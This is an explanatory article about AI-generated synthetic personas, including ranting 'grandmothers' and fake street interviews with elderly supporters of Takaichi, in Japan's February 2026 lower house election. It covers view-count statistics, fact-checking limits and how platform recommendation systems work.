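# AI-generated grandmothers ranting about politics on YouTube in Japan's February 2026 election

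## The February 2026 election and the spread of AI video

During the campaign for Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026, YouTube carried videos of elderly women ranting about politics. The women were synthetic personas, invented people who speak as if real but whose faces and voices come from generative AI, software that creates text, pictures, sound or video from written instructions. The Japan Times covered the wave of fabricated election content on 7 February, the day before the vote, according to Business & Human Rights Centre's *Japan* (2026), a short summary for people who follow the conduct of companies. The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*, a technology site's digest of the Japan Times reporting, reports that one channel of AI grandmothers had nearly six million views.

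### An election at sixteen days' notice

Sanae Takaichi had been prime minister for about three months when she called the election. In October 2025 she became leader of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the postwar period. Komeito, a Buddhist party, then ended its 26-year alliance with the LDP. *The LDP Achieves a Historic Victory in Japan's General Election* (2026), a note from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, describes how Takaichi replaced Komeito with the right-wing Japan Innovation Party.

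The new coalition was one seat short of a majority in the lower house. The LDP went into the campaign with 198 of the 465 seats, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Ruling LDP Claims Historic Win in Lower House Election*, and its partner had 34. The coalition was also in a minority in the upper house. But Takaichi was doing well in the polls, and a Japanese prime minister can dissolve the lower house early. *Takaichi Dominates Japan's Lower House Election*, an analysis by Nakano and Szechenyi for a Washington think tank, describes the vote as a gamble on that popularity. Her critics suspected a different motive. Global Voices' *Why Japan's upcoming lower house election feels like a race to the bottom*, an opinion piece by a foreign resident of Japan, quotes the former foreign minister Makiko Tanaka, who suggested on television that a dissolution was the quickest way to bury questions about political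 money and the LDP's ties to the Unification Church.

Takaichi dissolved the chamber on 23 January, official campaigning began on 27 January, and Japan voted on 8 February. Jiji Press' *Voters Show Mixed Reactions to New Centrist Party's Stump Speeches* (2026) noted that the 16 days between dissolution and vote were the fewest since the Second World War. Only 12 were official campaign days. Severe winter weather disrupted canvassing in some regions.

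In January, the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito, until recently rivals, formed the main opposition party, the Centrist Reform Alliance, with Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito as co-leaders. Voters had a few weeks at most to get used to the new name, the new emblem and the unfamiliar pair of leaders. Among the smaller parties, the Democratic Party for the People is centrist and appeals increasingly to younger voters, while the far-right Sanseito campaigns under the slogan "Japanese First".

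The LDP won by a landslide. It took 315 seats and its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, took 36, according to *衆議院議員総選挙・最高裁判所裁判官国民審査結果調* (2026), the official tables that Japan's internal affairs ministry (総務省) published on 13 February. The coalition's 351 seats are well above the two-thirds it needs to override the upper house. The Centrist Reform Alliance won 49 seats, the Democratic Party for the People 28, Sanseito 15 and Team Mirai, a newcomer to the chamber, 11. Turnout was 56.26%, up from 53.85% in 2024.

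Many news reports give the LDP 316 seats instead. One of them, *A Landslide for Takaichi's LDP* (2026), counts four independents where the ministry lists five, so the press probably counted one independent constituency winner as LDP. It also gives the Centrist Reform Alliance 172 seats before the election.

The LDP's gain in seats makes the shift in opinion look larger than it was. The party won 248 of the 289 single-seat constituencies with 49% of the vote. On the second ballot, where people vote for a party and seats are allocated in proportion to votes, it took 37%. Both vote shares were about ten points higher than in 2024, a large gain but much smaller than the increase in seats, from 198 to 315. Any effect of online video would be part of that ten-point gain, and the new prime minister's popularity already explains much of it.

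*YouTube Shorts Shook Up Japan's Election* (2026), an article in South Korea's Financial News, cites figures from the Asahi Shimbun newspaper showing that YouTube users posted about 90,000 election-related videos during the campaign. These drew roughly 2.8 billion views, ten times the total for the 2024 election. A view is one counted play, so the total is a poor measure of how many people watched or for how long. The average was about 31,000 views per video, but a few hits may account for much of the total. The figures cover all election-related videos, whether or not they involved AI.

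Some of this material was simply entertainment. Global Voices describes a video about the election, edited to match the opening titles of the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, that passed 100,000 views within a day. In a popular comment on it, one viewer admitted to enjoying the past half-year of politics as a show, while knowing that this was bad. Viewers who watch politics this way would presumably also watch videos of grandmothers ranting about it.

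The share of campaign video made with AI is much less certain. The Decoder described a "flood" of AI-generated fakes. The Japanese brand-protection company GMOブランドセキュリティ and its partner NABLAS studied campaign posts and detected no marked increase in AI fakes on X, TikTok and Facebook (*2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告*, 2026). Their study left out YouTube, where the grandmother videos appeared, so it doesn't show whether AI fakes increased there.

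### How one person makes a talking figure

AI tools can produce a video of a talking person without an actor, camera or microphone. The maker first writes a script of a few sentences, or asks a chatbot to draft one, and then types a description into a text-to-video tool, which generates a short clip from it. The maker might describe a woman of about eighty at a kitchen table, looking into the lens and visibly annoyed. If the woman looks wrong, the maker changes the wording and tries again.

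The maker then gives the figure a voice. Some tools generate speech together with the picture, so the lips move in time with the words. With others, the maker runs the script through a speech synthesiser and uses another program to match the mouth to the sound. Finally, the maker joins the clips, perhaps adds captions, and uploads the file.

The second video takes less work than the first because the description of the woman already exists and only the script has to change. The method therefore suits a channel, which needs a steady supply of new videos with a recognisable face, better than it suits a single elaborate hoax. This describes the general method. The Decoder did not report which tools the grandmother channel used or how many people ran it.

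Uploading can also remove evidence of how a video was made. Image and video files often carry metadata, which may record when they were created and with what device or program. GMOブランドセキュリティ found that much of the material on the three platforms it examined had lost its metadata, which it attributes to the platforms re-encoding files when users post them. Anyone who later tries to trace a clip may have little evidence beyond the picture itself.

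According to the same study, people without specialist knowledge can now easily produce images, video, sound and text. Before the vote, an editorial in The Japan News reported a widespread view that disinformation was getting worse because AI lets anyone create fake videos. Neither source measured how this ease of use affected the campaign, but a case from the previous autumn illustrates what the tools could already do.

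On 30 September 2025 a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck the Philippine island of Cebu and killed more than 70 people. Fake footage of the damage appeared soon afterwards. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *情報戦・認知戦ニュースレター* (2025), a Japanese newsletter on information warfare, reports the findings of Eurovision News, which examined the clips. TikTok videos of collapsed buildings and rubble had drawn more than 760,000 views and 13,000 likes in eight hours, and they showed far worse destruction than the earthquake had caused. The videos had the mark of Veo, Google's text-to-video tool, in the lower right corner.

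Such a mark, called a visible watermark, tells viewers which AI tool or publisher made the picture. The person who posted the clips had not disclosed the use of AI, and according to the newsletter, many viewers may have taken them for real. So four months before the Japanese election, a text-to-video tool could already produce scenes that passed as news footage on a phone, at least among people who did not look for the watermark in the corner of the screen. An elderly woman talking indoors is arguably easier to generate than a ruined city.

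### False claims, deepfakes and invented people

Press coverage of the campaign tended to group all misleading material together. The Decoder's digest, for example, covers a fabricated video of two party leaders, then the grandmother channel, then a survey about belief in fake news. But a false claim, a deepfake and an invented speaker deceive people in different ways, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

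False claims can spread without AI. Global Voices reports that misinformation about the supposed privileges of foreign residents spread widely online during the upper house election of July 2025. People can pass on such a claim in plain text, and a fact-checker can check it against the rules on what foreign residents actually receive, regardless of who said it first.

A deepfake is a video, image or audio clip made or altered by AI that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. J-CAST ニュース's *選挙での中傷動画根絶は出来るか、国会で与野党が法案成立で合意* (2026) gives an example from 28 January, the day after campaigning began: an AI-made fake video of a speech by Takaichi. The main question in such a case is whether the event took place. The real person can deny it, and reporters can look for the original recording or ask people who were there.

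One of the most widely viewed fakes of the campaign used AI to alter an official Centrist Reform Alliance broadcast so that Noda and Saito appeared to dance together. It had more than 1.6 million views on X, according to The Star's *Japan election*. The clip meets the definition of a deepfake, since the two men never danced in that broadcast, but few viewers are likely to have believed they did. If the clip did any harm, it was probably through ridicule. The view count doesn't show whether people laughed at the two leaders, laughed along with them or scrolled past.

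Another fake had more potential to mislead than the dance video. The Decoder describes a video of two party leaders alongside a red, communist-style logo, as if they were unveiling their party's emblem. It does not name the leaders. The likeliest target is the Centrist Reform Alliance, because it had two leaders and an emblem that few voters could yet have known well, though this is an inference. The deepfake put real politicians in a scene that never happened, and it also misrepresented what their party stands for, which the dance did not. A viewer who had first heard of the party two weeks earlier would have had little reason to find the logo odd.

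The grandmother videos mostly fit neither group. They do not attribute invented words to a real person, and their complaints about politicians are usually opinions, which a fact-checker cannot rate true or false. But the speaker is not real. Viewers may think they are hearing an old woman who has lived through many governments and is fed up with this one, when the script is by someone whose age, nationality and politics they do not know. The same is true of the AI clips of elderly Takaichi supporters that circulated during the campaign.

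The boundary is blurred, because a rant can contain false claims and a persona can introduce a deepfake. The Decoder quotes none of the grandmothers' lines, so its account does not show how often they made factual errors. GMOブランドセキュリティ says of AI material in general that using AI does not in itself make something disinformation, and that a growing share of what circulates does not fit a simple division into true and false. Some people openly use an invented character for satire or to speak without showing their own face, which does not deceive an audience that knows the character is invented.

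The difference also affects who can object. Noda and Saito could complain about a fake video of them dancing, and a party can publish its real logo. When the speaker is an invented grandmother, no real woman can deny having said the words. Unless the maker or the platform labels the video, viewers have to work out for themselves that she is not a real person.

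## The grandmother videos: what they said and how many views they drew

The Japan Times article of 7 February, *In Japan, generative AI takes fake election news to new levels*, described "grannies" venting in public about political nonsense. The Decoder mentioned the case in one sentence, which gave a figure of nearly six million views. Business & Human Rights Centre's summary of the Japan Times article did not mention the grandmothers.

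The article was about a much wider trend. According to Business & Human Rights Centre's summary, more Japanese voters now rely on social media for political news, and anyone can hope to make quick money from realistic AI fakes because platforms reward accounts that attract many views. So little detail about the grandmother channel is available probably because it was just one example of how far such material can spread, and a striking number was enough to show that.

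### One channel, several grandmothers

The Decoder describes one channel that featured more than one grandmother, and attributes the six million views to that channel. Neither summary mentions a second channel. Other people may well have copied the format, since it costs so little to make, but the six million figure can't be used to estimate how many views they drew.

The format is known only in outline. Elderly women complained about politics "in public", which could mean that the videos showed them outdoors or just that anyone could watch. If they stood in a street, the videos would have looked a little like the fake street interviews that also circulated during the campaign, in which AI-generated reporters question passers-by. The Decoder mentions no reporter, though. It also gives no running time, so the videos may have been Shorts, the vertical clips that YouTube plays one after another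 in a feed, or something longer.

A bigger gap is that The Decoder names no party or politician that the grandmothers criticised. "Political nonsense" could cover the government, the opposition or politicians in general. A rant against one party works much like an attack advertisement, while a rant against all of them might persuade people not to vote. Without knowing the targets, there is no basis for deciding which of these the channel resembled. The AI clips of elderly people cheering for Prime Minister Takaichi don't settle the question. They used similar-looking characters, but their message was different, and nobody has shown that the same people made both.

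The Decoder does not give the channel's name, its launch date or the number of videos on it, or say whether the videos had an AI label. At the time, YouTube required uploaders to disclose realistic scenes made with AI but exempted clearly unrealistic material. A maker could perhaps have argued that a comic granny was exempt. Without a description of any AI label or of the comments under the videos, it is impossible to tell whether viewers took the women for real people or enjoyed them as cartoon characters.

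Viewers could have tried to check whether the videos were AI-generated, but the available methods are poor. GMOブランドセキュリティ concluded from its study of campaign posts that outsiders cannot accurately identify AI fakes with current technology, and that the best clue is a visible watermark. Asking a chatbot can mislead viewers further. The Decoder reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, flagged a candidate's genuine footage of a large rally crowd as AI-generated.

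The Decoder calls this episode an example of the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains when real evidence can be dismissed as AI-made. The label better fits its other example, in which Donald Trump claimed that authentic photographs of a Kamala Harris rally were AI fakes, whereas the Japanese candidate was telling the truth and a machine got it wrong. In both cases, the false accusation sounds reasonable because people know that AI can produce a convincing crowd or grandmother.

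### Why fact-checkers had little to work with

The Japan Fact-check Center, which investigates online claims, counted 96 articles from the campaign in which it and the country's newspapers and broadcasters examined false or misleading information. Sixteen dealt with suspected AI material, compared with one in the upper house election of July 2025. The centre's editor, Daisuke Furuta, reports the tally in *AI氾濫が民主主義を侵食する* (2026), an article for an election-awareness magazine.

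The tally counts what fact-checkers chose to investigate, so a rise from one to sixteen doesn't mean that AI fakes became sixteen times as common. Editors may have been looking harder for them. Furuta's article mentions AI videos supporting the prime minister, but it doesn't mention the grandmother channel.

Furuta's account of short videos suggests why such a channel might escape scrutiny. Fact-checkers can examine a written post's evidence and logic directly, but with video, somebody must first transcribe an enormous number of clips and pick out the suspicious ones. Clips of under a minute also tend to omit data and context and leave an emotional impression. Even after transcription, a rant that is mostly opinion contains few factual claims to check.

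Furuta says most people who post these short political videos are anonymous. The Decoder does not identify the operator of the grandmother channel, and its description could fit a student as well as a marketing company. Business & Human Rights Centre's emphasis on quick money makes a commercial motive plausible. But neither summary reports the channel's income, and a channel can get millions of views without earning anything if YouTube has not admitted it to its payment scheme.

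Political motives are also possible, though nobody has shown a link between the grandmother channel and either of two online campaigns described in the press. In late April the weekly magazine Shukan Bunshun alleged that Takaichi's publicly funded first secretary and others had made and posted videos attacking politicians, during the 2025 LDP leadership race and again for the February election. Takaichi denied reports that her camp had spread smear videos through anonymous accounts, according to The Star's *Japan PM Takaichi denies online smear campaign against opponents by her camp* (2026). Furuta also cites press reports of China-linked accounts campaigning against Takaichi.

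### What YouTube counts as a view

The best-known fact about the channel is its view count. YouTube displays the views for each public video and adds them up into a channel total. One person can add many views by rewatching a video or watching several, so the total can be larger than the number of people who watched.

View counts became an even weaker measure for Shorts on 31 March 2025, when YouTube dropped its minimum watch time. Before then, it counted a view only after someone had watched a Short for an undisclosed number of seconds. Since then, it has counted a view each time a Short starts to play or replay, and the public sees this larger number. YouTube still uses the older measure, now called "engaged views", to work out payments, and creators can see it in their private statistics.

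The new rule matters because Shorts play automatically. Someone who flicks through twenty clips in a minute adds a view to all twenty, including any that played for only half a second. Shorts also loop, so a clip left running can add more views. Longer videos still work differently because a viewer usually has to choose one, although YouTube doesn't publish the exact threshold for counting those views either.

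The six million views could have come from far fewer people, as an example with invented inputs illustrates. Suppose the grandmother videos were Shorts and half of the plays ended within the first few seconds, leaving three million. If the people who stayed watched an average of ten videos each, the audience was 300,000, some of whom would have been too young to vote or living outside Japan. If they watched an average of two each, the audience was 1.5 million. The inputs could be too high or too low, and the channel's view total would be the same.

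The number could also be too low, because it leaves out copies that other users uploaded to TikTok or X and counts a family watching together as one play. A popular clip might have many such uncounted viewers. Still, the total does not show that six million voters saw the grandmothers.

The Decoder also does not specify when the channel collected its views. The easiest figure for a reporter to find is the total on the channel's page, which covers every public video since the channel began. If The Decoder used that total, some of the views could date from before Takaichi called the election. The channel may also have gained views after the Japan Times article appeared, which would make the final number higher than six million.

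### Six million among 2.8 billion

The channel's six million views equal about 0.2% of the 2.8 billion views the Asahi Shimbun counted for election videos. This comparison assumes, without confirmation, that all the channel's views came during the campaign and that the newspaper's count included videos of this kind.

The headline of Asia Business Daily's *YouTube Reshapes Japan's Election*, a South Korean report on the Asahi findings, gives the 2.8 billion as a two-year total. The article itself refers to the campaign period, as does Financial News, so the headline is almost certainly a mistake.

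Masamitsu Takahashi of the news agency Jiji Press, writing in the same magazine as Furuta, puts the LDP's party-list vote at 21.02 million, or 36.72% of the total, which implies about 57 million valid party votes. The 2.8 billion views come to about 49 for each person who cast one of those votes, or four a day over the 12 official days of campaigning. Viewing was surely uneven, with many voters watching nothing and some people watching a great deal.

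The channel drew as many views as about 190 average videos in the Asahi count, but how well its individual videos did depends on how many it posted, and that number is missing. With 30 videos, it would have averaged about 200,000 views per video, more than six times the Asahi average of 31,000, while with 200 it would have been close to that average.

A single clip of the real prime minister could reach the same level of views. The most-viewed video of Takaichi in the Asahi analysis was a Short about a handshake with a supporter, with more than 5.8 million views when the newspaper counted. In it, someone pulls Takaichi's hand hard. She then raises the taped hand and says with a smile that she is fine because it has been treated. The injury was in the news at the time because Takaichi had pulled out of a televised party debate on the public broadcaster NHK on 1 February, saying that enthusiastic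 supporters had hurt her hand and that her rheumatoid arthritis had made it swell.

The LDP's own advertising drew far more views. On 26 January, the day before official campaigning began, the party uploaded a video message in which Takaichi tells viewers they have to build the future with their own hands. By 4 February it had more than 100 million views, according to Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026), which calls this a rarity for a political video. Some people asked how much the party had spent on advertising, since promotion on X and other social media was thought to explain part of the surge.

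Adnkronos' *2026 POLLS* (2026), a fuller version of the agency's story, shows how unusual the number was. The message reached 100 million views in about ten days. The record for a music video on YouTube in Japan, set by the pop duo Yoasobi's "Idol", was 35 days. The LDP's channel had only about 196,000 subscribers, a third as many as Sanseito's. The LDP's previous most-viewed video, which featured then prime minister Shigeru Ishiba before the 2024 election, had about 22 million views.

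| Video or group of videos | Views | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother channel, all videos | Nearly 6 million, dates unknown | The Decoder |
| Takaichi handshake clip | More than 5.8 million | Financial News |
| LDP video message from Takaichi | More than 100 million by 4 February | Jiji Press |
| Videos related to the Centrist Reform Alliance | About 140 million | Financial News |
| Videos related to the LDP | About 230 million | Financial News |
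| Videos related to Takaichi | About 450 million | Financial News |
| All election videos in the Asahi count | About 2.8 billion | Financial News |

These figures are not fully consistent. If the most-viewed Takaichi video in the Asahi analysis had 5.8 million views, the ranking must have left out the LDP message, which had passed 100 million almost three weeks before the newspaper published. The newspaper may have excluded it because the party uploaded it a day early, or because many of its views came from advertising. Neither Korean report gives a reason. If the 2.8 billion figure also excludes the message, the channel's share of all views was slightly below 0.2%.

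The message drew nearly five times as many views as the LDP received party-list votes. A party may pay to show its video to people who never looked for it, and the view count includes them along with fans. The grandmother channel's operator could have bought promotion too, though The Decoder gives no sign of it.

Part of the reported tenfold rise in views from the October 2024 election may come from a change in how YouTube counts them. Five months after that election, YouTube dropped the minimum watching time for a view on Shorts. Financial News and Asia Business Daily mention no adjustment for this. The rule change seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, particularly as it did not affect longer videos, but viewing probably grew less than tenfold.

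### Praise for Takaichi, criticism of the opposition

The Asahi Shimbun also found that about half of the 100 most-viewed videos related to Prime Minister Takaichi presented her positively, while 80% of the top videos related to the Centrist Reform Alliance were negative. When the newspaper analysed videos about Ishiba in the same way for the 2024 election, when he led the LDP, 80% were negative.

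In fifteen months, the governing party's leader went from being a target to being something of an attraction. The half not counted as positive may not all have been hostile, since the Korean reports give no split between negative and neutral. The Japan Fact-check Center noticed the same shift. Furuta refers to the centre's analysis, whose title describes a surge in YouTube videos favourable to the LDP, driven by Takaichi's popularity and by short clips that compete on impressions more than on policy.

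Commenters on the handshake clip and the second most popular video often called Takaichi "kind" or compared her to an "auntie". In the second video, she has a light exchange in a television studio with Hirofumi Yoshimura, who leads the LDP's coalition partner, about sharing out the work. Neither clip has much to do with policy. Their appeal comes from a likeable older woman who seems to be speaking naturally, which is also roughly what a maker of AI grandmothers would be trying to imitate. It is not known whether the channel's operator had that in mind.

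Katsuhiro Yoneshige, who heads the news technology company JX Press, argued in Financial News that YouTube has many conservative viewers and that a single person can now attract as much interest as a whole party. Many of Takaichi's supporters also value information from social media and are hostile to the traditional press. These points would help to explain why favourable clips did so well, but they do not show who watched the grandmother videos, since complaints about politics can appeal to people of any party.

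The Asahi Shimbun said the positive videos appeared to have raised support for Takaichi. The evidence for that is weaker, because the people who made and watched the videos may already have liked her. Takahashi notes that cabinet approval jumped to around 70% right after Takaichi took office in October 2025, months before the campaign clips existed, and stayed high. Support for the LDP itself remained at around 30%.

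Polling during the campaign does not rule out a late effect from the videos. Masao Matsumoto, a specialist in election surveys at Saitama University, reports that the share of respondents who intended to vote for an LDP candidate in their constituency rose from 23% at the end of January to 31% in the survey of 3 to 5 February. The share who intended to vote for the party on the second ballot rose less, from 23% to 26%. Matsumoto's surveys had hundreds of thousands of respondents, so the rise is unlikely to be noise. But support for the Centrist Reform Alliance's candidates also rose, from 12% to 14%, despite the hostile videos, as undecided voters made up their minds. The surveys did not track what people had watched on YouTube.

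## Fake street interviews with elderly supporters of the prime minister

Some of the AI-made pensioners in the campaign were supporters of the prime minister. The Japan Fact-check Center (JFC) published an explainer on AI fakes in the election whose title began 高市首相を熱狂的に応援する高齢者, or roughly "elderly people fervently supporting Prime Minister Takaichi". The title then mentioned the "dancing Centrists", the altered broadcast of Noda and Saito.

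Political fakes usually attack someone, but Furuta, the centre's editor, notes that this election also produced some that supported the prime minister. Furuta calls these deepfakes, a word he uses for AI fakes in general. "Synthetic personas" is a better term for the elderly supporters, assuming their makers did not copy real people.

The OECD's public database of AI incidents includes a similar case. *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election*, an entry dated 3 February, five days before the vote, describes people using generative AI to simulate street interviews supporting a candidate. The videos drew millions of views, and fact-checkers warned the public about them. These may well be the clips in the JFC's explainer, since the format and timing fit. But the entry doesn't name the candidate or platform, or mention the speakers' age. AI also wrote the entry's text,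 which makes it a weak source for details.

The OECD database separates hazards, which could cause harm, from incidents, which already have. The entry classifies the Japanese clips as an incident because millions had already viewed them. That is a low standard of proof, since a view count does not show how many people believed the clips.

Neither Furuta nor the OECD quotes the supporters or gives view counts for individual clips. No known report links the clips to the grandmother channel.

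The makers of the fake interviews are also unknown. According to Jiji Press' *Japan PM Takaichi Denies Sharing Defamatory Videos on Rivals*, the videos that Shukan Bunshun attributed to Takaichi's camp attacked rivals such as Shinjiro Koizumi and Katsuya Okada. Even if that allegation were true, it wouldn't show who made the interviews with her supposed elderly supporters. The maker could have been a fan or someone who had noticed that videos about Takaichi did well.

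The format was already in use by July 2025, when PressOne.PH's *FACT-CHECK* (2025) exposed an AI-generated Facebook video of a reporter interviewing a man holding a placard at a street protest in the Philippines.

### How a few invented voters look like a crowd

A fake street interview seems closer to a survey than a video of one grandmother ranting into the camera, which presents only one person's opinion even to viewers who think she is real. In the interview, viewers see a reporter stop several strangers, apparently at random, and hear them agree with one another. They may conclude that most people would have given the same answer.

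AI-generated street interviews can mislead viewers about how many people share an opinion, even if no speaker states a false fact. Real street interviews are also poor evidence of public opinion, because an editor can cut everyone who disagrees, but the reporter at least has to find people who hold the view. With AI, one person can write the questions and all the answers.

Such a sample could mislead viewers about how older people planned to vote. In the last of Matsumoto's campaign polls, which drew respondents at random, 34% of those aged 70 or over intended to vote for the LDP's candidate in their constituency, and 24% for the Centrist Reform Alliance's. On the party ballot, the LDP's lead was narrower, at 31% to 27%.

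The opposition party was in fact far more popular with older people than with any other age group. Only 7% of respondents under 30 planned to vote for its constituency candidates.

Fake street interviews can show five out of five people over 70 choosing the LDP candidate in their constituency every time. With 34% of that age group choosing the LDP candidate, a reporter who asked five of them at random would have about a one in 220 chance (0.34⁵) of getting that result.

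Around 70% of the public approved of Takaichi's cabinet, so five people chosen at random would all approve about one time in six. Viewers who concluded from the clips that she was popular would have been right, but the clips would have misled anyone who took them to show that nearly all old people were voting for the LDP, or that ordinary supporters were as ecstatic as the ones on screen.

It's also hard to say how such a false impression would affect voters. Some people like to join the winning side, while others stay home if they think the result is safe. Opponents might turn out in larger numbers because the apparent enthusiasm alarms them. The clips' makers may not have intended any of these effects, particularly if they only wanted views.

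Video makers who do want to influence votes have some reasons to use elderly speakers. Older people vote more than the young. In a sample of polling records from this election, turnout was 71% among people aged 70 to 74 and 35% among those aged 20 to 24. Older speakers may also seem less likely to follow a fashion.

Matsumoto mentions the fan culture around Takaichi, known by names such as サナ活 ("Sana-katsu", roughly "Sanae fan activities"), and argues that young people set political trends that older people then join. A clip of wildly enthusiastic pensioners fits that pattern, so some viewers may have found it believable, while others may have found it funny.

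### Checking the opinion of someone who does not exist

The Japan Fact-check Center (JFC) checks claims that people present as facts, not their opinions. Its *Activity Report* gives the example of someone who says it is cloudy, thinks it looks like rain and decides to take an umbrella. The JFC would check only whether it was cloudy. It rates claims as accurate, almost accurate, baseless, inaccurate or false.

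Much of what people say in street interviews is opinion, which fact-checkers can't rate true or false. An AI-generated pensioner calling Takaichi the best prime minister in years would be one example. If the pensioner added that Takaichi had already abolished the sales tax on food, fact-checkers could check the law and rate the claim false. A video maker who sticks to praise therefore gives them fewer claims to check than one who invents achievements.

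A Facebook video from December 2025 was easier to disprove because it gave specific figures and named a newspaper, though these details may also have made it more convincing. Citing the Asahi Shimbun, it claimed that Kimi Onoda, the economic security minister, had frozen Chinese funds in Japan, including 64,000 accounts and 18,700 properties. Commenters praised the Takaichi government for this. The JFC found no such news report and rated the claim false, and Onoda called it a complete hoax.

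An image that spread on X in May 2026 is closer to the fake interviews with elderly supporters. It imitated a television news programme and showed a foreign-looking man, with captions calling New Year shrine visits discriminatory. The person who posted it described it as evidence of a Muslim invasion, and X displayed the post more than 1.1 million times. The JFC showed that the image came from an AI tool, but did not try to rate the opinion about shrine visits.

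In that case, the invented man expressed a view that the intended audience would hate. The same technique can produce fake opponents as well as fake supporters. A viewer who thinks the man is real may overestimate how many people want to stop shrine visits, just as a viewer of the Takaichi clips may overestimate how many pensioners adore the prime minister.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, checked a similar video before the elections of 7 May 2026 in Scotland, Wales and parts of England. The video, posted on Facebook, appeared to show a presenter asking people in the street how they would vote. All of them answered Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, except for one man who chose Restore, a smaller party on the right. His answer may make the video slightly more believable, since unanimous answers would look staged. Nobody in the video chose a party to the left of Reform.

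Full Fact checked the claim that the video showed several people saying how they planned to vote. Although the video consisted of opinions, this was a factual question, because the claim is true only if the people exist. Full Fact did not judge whether voting for Reform was a good idea. It concluded that the video was fake. It had already checked AI material from the same account, and argued that unlabelled posts like this can undermine democracy by deceiving voters about what is real.

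This is probably the best approach to an invented speaker, but it corrects only part of the mistake. Readers learn that these voters do not exist, but not how many real people intend to vote for Reform, so anyone who already thinks the party is popular can accept the verdict and still think so. A fact-checker could add a poll. For the Japanese clips, that would mean telling readers that about a third of people over 70 planned to vote for the LDP's candidates and that Takaichi really was popular, though the second point might please whoever made the clips.

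Opinions are also harder to correct through search engines, which the JFC considers an important route to readers. Its fact-check of the "chemtrail" conspiracy theory ranks high on Google, so people who hear the word and look it up can find a reliable explanation. A video of an old man saying he likes the prime minister gives viewers no unusual word to search for, and they are unlikely to look him up unless they already suspect he is fake.

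### Signs that a speaker is fake

The British video contained SynthID, an invisible watermark, in both the picture and the sound. SynthID marks content from Google's AI tools, but the JFC also found it in the shrine image, which came from an OpenAI tool. The watermark is strong evidence that content was made with AI, but content without it may have been made with an AI tool that doesn't add it.

Full Fact also found mistakes in the background: strange writing on a bus stop, a number 73 bus whose destination was just "London", and a shop called "Local Shop". Fake street interviews may be easier to expose than a fake video of a grandmother in her kitchen, because a street has many signs, vehicles and shopfronts that somebody can compare with the real place.

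The JFC looks for similar errors. In a 15-second video of giant hailstones in India, it noticed that a roof collapsed before the ice hit it and that a large block vanished into a narrow gap beside a car. It also ran the video through a detection tool, which rated it probably AI-made.

Such clues are becoming less reliable. Furuta says blurred faces and unnatural mouth movements used to give fakes away, but many fakes now match real footage in lighting, blinking rhythm and small changes in the voice.

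Some viewers are also unsure whether an image is real even when it has a visible watermark. In November 2025, an AI image of a burning Temu warehouse spread as a joke about the Chinese online shop's low prices. It carried the Grok logo, which one commenter pointed out, but another still asked whether the image was real.

### The centre's work during the election

The JFC published 25 fact-checks and six explainers about the election, according to Furuta's presentation on its work. Other fact-checking organisations and major news media produced 71 pieces. Furuta's tally of 96 articles matches the 25 fact-checks plus these 71 pieces, so it appears to leave out the explainers. Its 16 suspected AI cases may therefore not include the fake interviews with elderly supporters, unless someone also fact-checked them separately.

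The centre's articles covered errors about candidates and parties, unsupported allegations of election fraud, and statements by the candidates. Some explainers warned readers before the vote about the kinds of false information that tend to appear, and others looked back at the campaign.

Checking these clips one by one is a lot of work for the Japan Fact-check Center's small team of journalists and paid student interns. The center decides what to check by considering how many people a claim affects, how serious the effect is and how close it is to their lives. It uses shares and views to help judge how many people are affected. Fifty clips with modest audiences could therefore each seem too minor to check, even if together they reached more people than one famous fake. An explainer suits such clips better than individual fact checks because it can describe the whole group without rating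 each one.

Warning people in advance, which fact-checkers call prebunking, has a similar advantage. The Japan Fact-check Center (日本ファクトチェックセンター) did this again before the Okinawa governor's election in September 2026, with an article listing typical election falsehoods, starting with fake images and videos of candidates. A warning about invented speakers could describe the street-interview format, so that viewers would know what to suspect before anyone had checked a particular clip.

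People may also start to dismiss genuine interviews. In a newsletter about AI images that had fooled news organisations, Furuta distinguished careful thinking from believing nothing and criticising everything. That distinction is sensible but hard to apply while scrolling through short videos.

Furuta expects the nationwide local elections of 2027 to be even harder for fact-checkers and predicts that they will not be able to keep up. The campaigns are shorter than those for national elections and take place all over the country at once.

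## How YouTube and TikTok promote and pay for such videos

YouTube and TikTok choose much of what people watch in their feeds, and both companies share money with some of the people who make the videos. Someone who makes AI grandmother videos for money therefore has to attract an audience and get into a payment program. Nobody has reported whether YouTube paid the grandmother channel.

### How a video finds an audience

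The YouTube and TikTok feeds both depend on a recommendation system, software that predicts which videos each person is likely to keep watching. A new video has no viewing history, so the system first shows it to some people and measures how they respond. If enough of them keep watching, the system shows it to more people with similar habits, and continues until the response weakens. If most of the first viewers swipe away, the video may reach few other people.

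YouTube says it uses clicks, watch time, shares, likes, dislikes and viewer survey answers to recommend videos. Shorts start without a click, so whether viewers keep watching or swipe away matters more for them. TikTok lists likes, shares, comments, follows, captions, sounds and hashtags among its signals. It gives more weight to whether a viewer finishes a longer video than to whether the viewer and creator live in the same country. Neither company publishes the exact weights, how many people are first shown a video, or what response it needs to reach a larger audience, so outsiders can't work out why one grandmother video became popular and another didn't.

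These signals measure interest, which is a poor guide to whether a speaker is real or telling the truth. Even a comment calling the grandmother an obvious fake counts as interest.

Systems designed to keep people engaged typically promote videos that stir emotion, according to News Arena's *AI politics* (2025), reprinted from The Conversation, where academics write for the public. Amusement can work as well as outrage, and a video of a furious old woman may provoke both.

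AI also makes it easy to keep trying different videos until one spreads. The same article describes a Facebook account that used to post real police videos alongside absurd AI scenes, such as people riding tigers. After OpenAI released a new version of its video generator Sora on 30 September 2025, the account began posting only fake deportation videos, several a day. Most drew hundreds of thousands of views, and one drew more than four million. Someone experimenting this way could end up making videos of political grandmothers without caring about politics, though the method would work equally well for a campaigner.

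A video can also collect many views without a devoted audience. *YouTube Clips and Broad but Shallow Attention to Candidates* (Sasahara, 2026) analysed 44,331 videos about the nine leading candidates for governor of Tokyo in 2024. Shinji Ishimaru, who had been unknown nationally, came second, and many people credited YouTube. Videos that mentioned him had about 36% fewer likes and 41% fewer comments than other videos with the same number of views.

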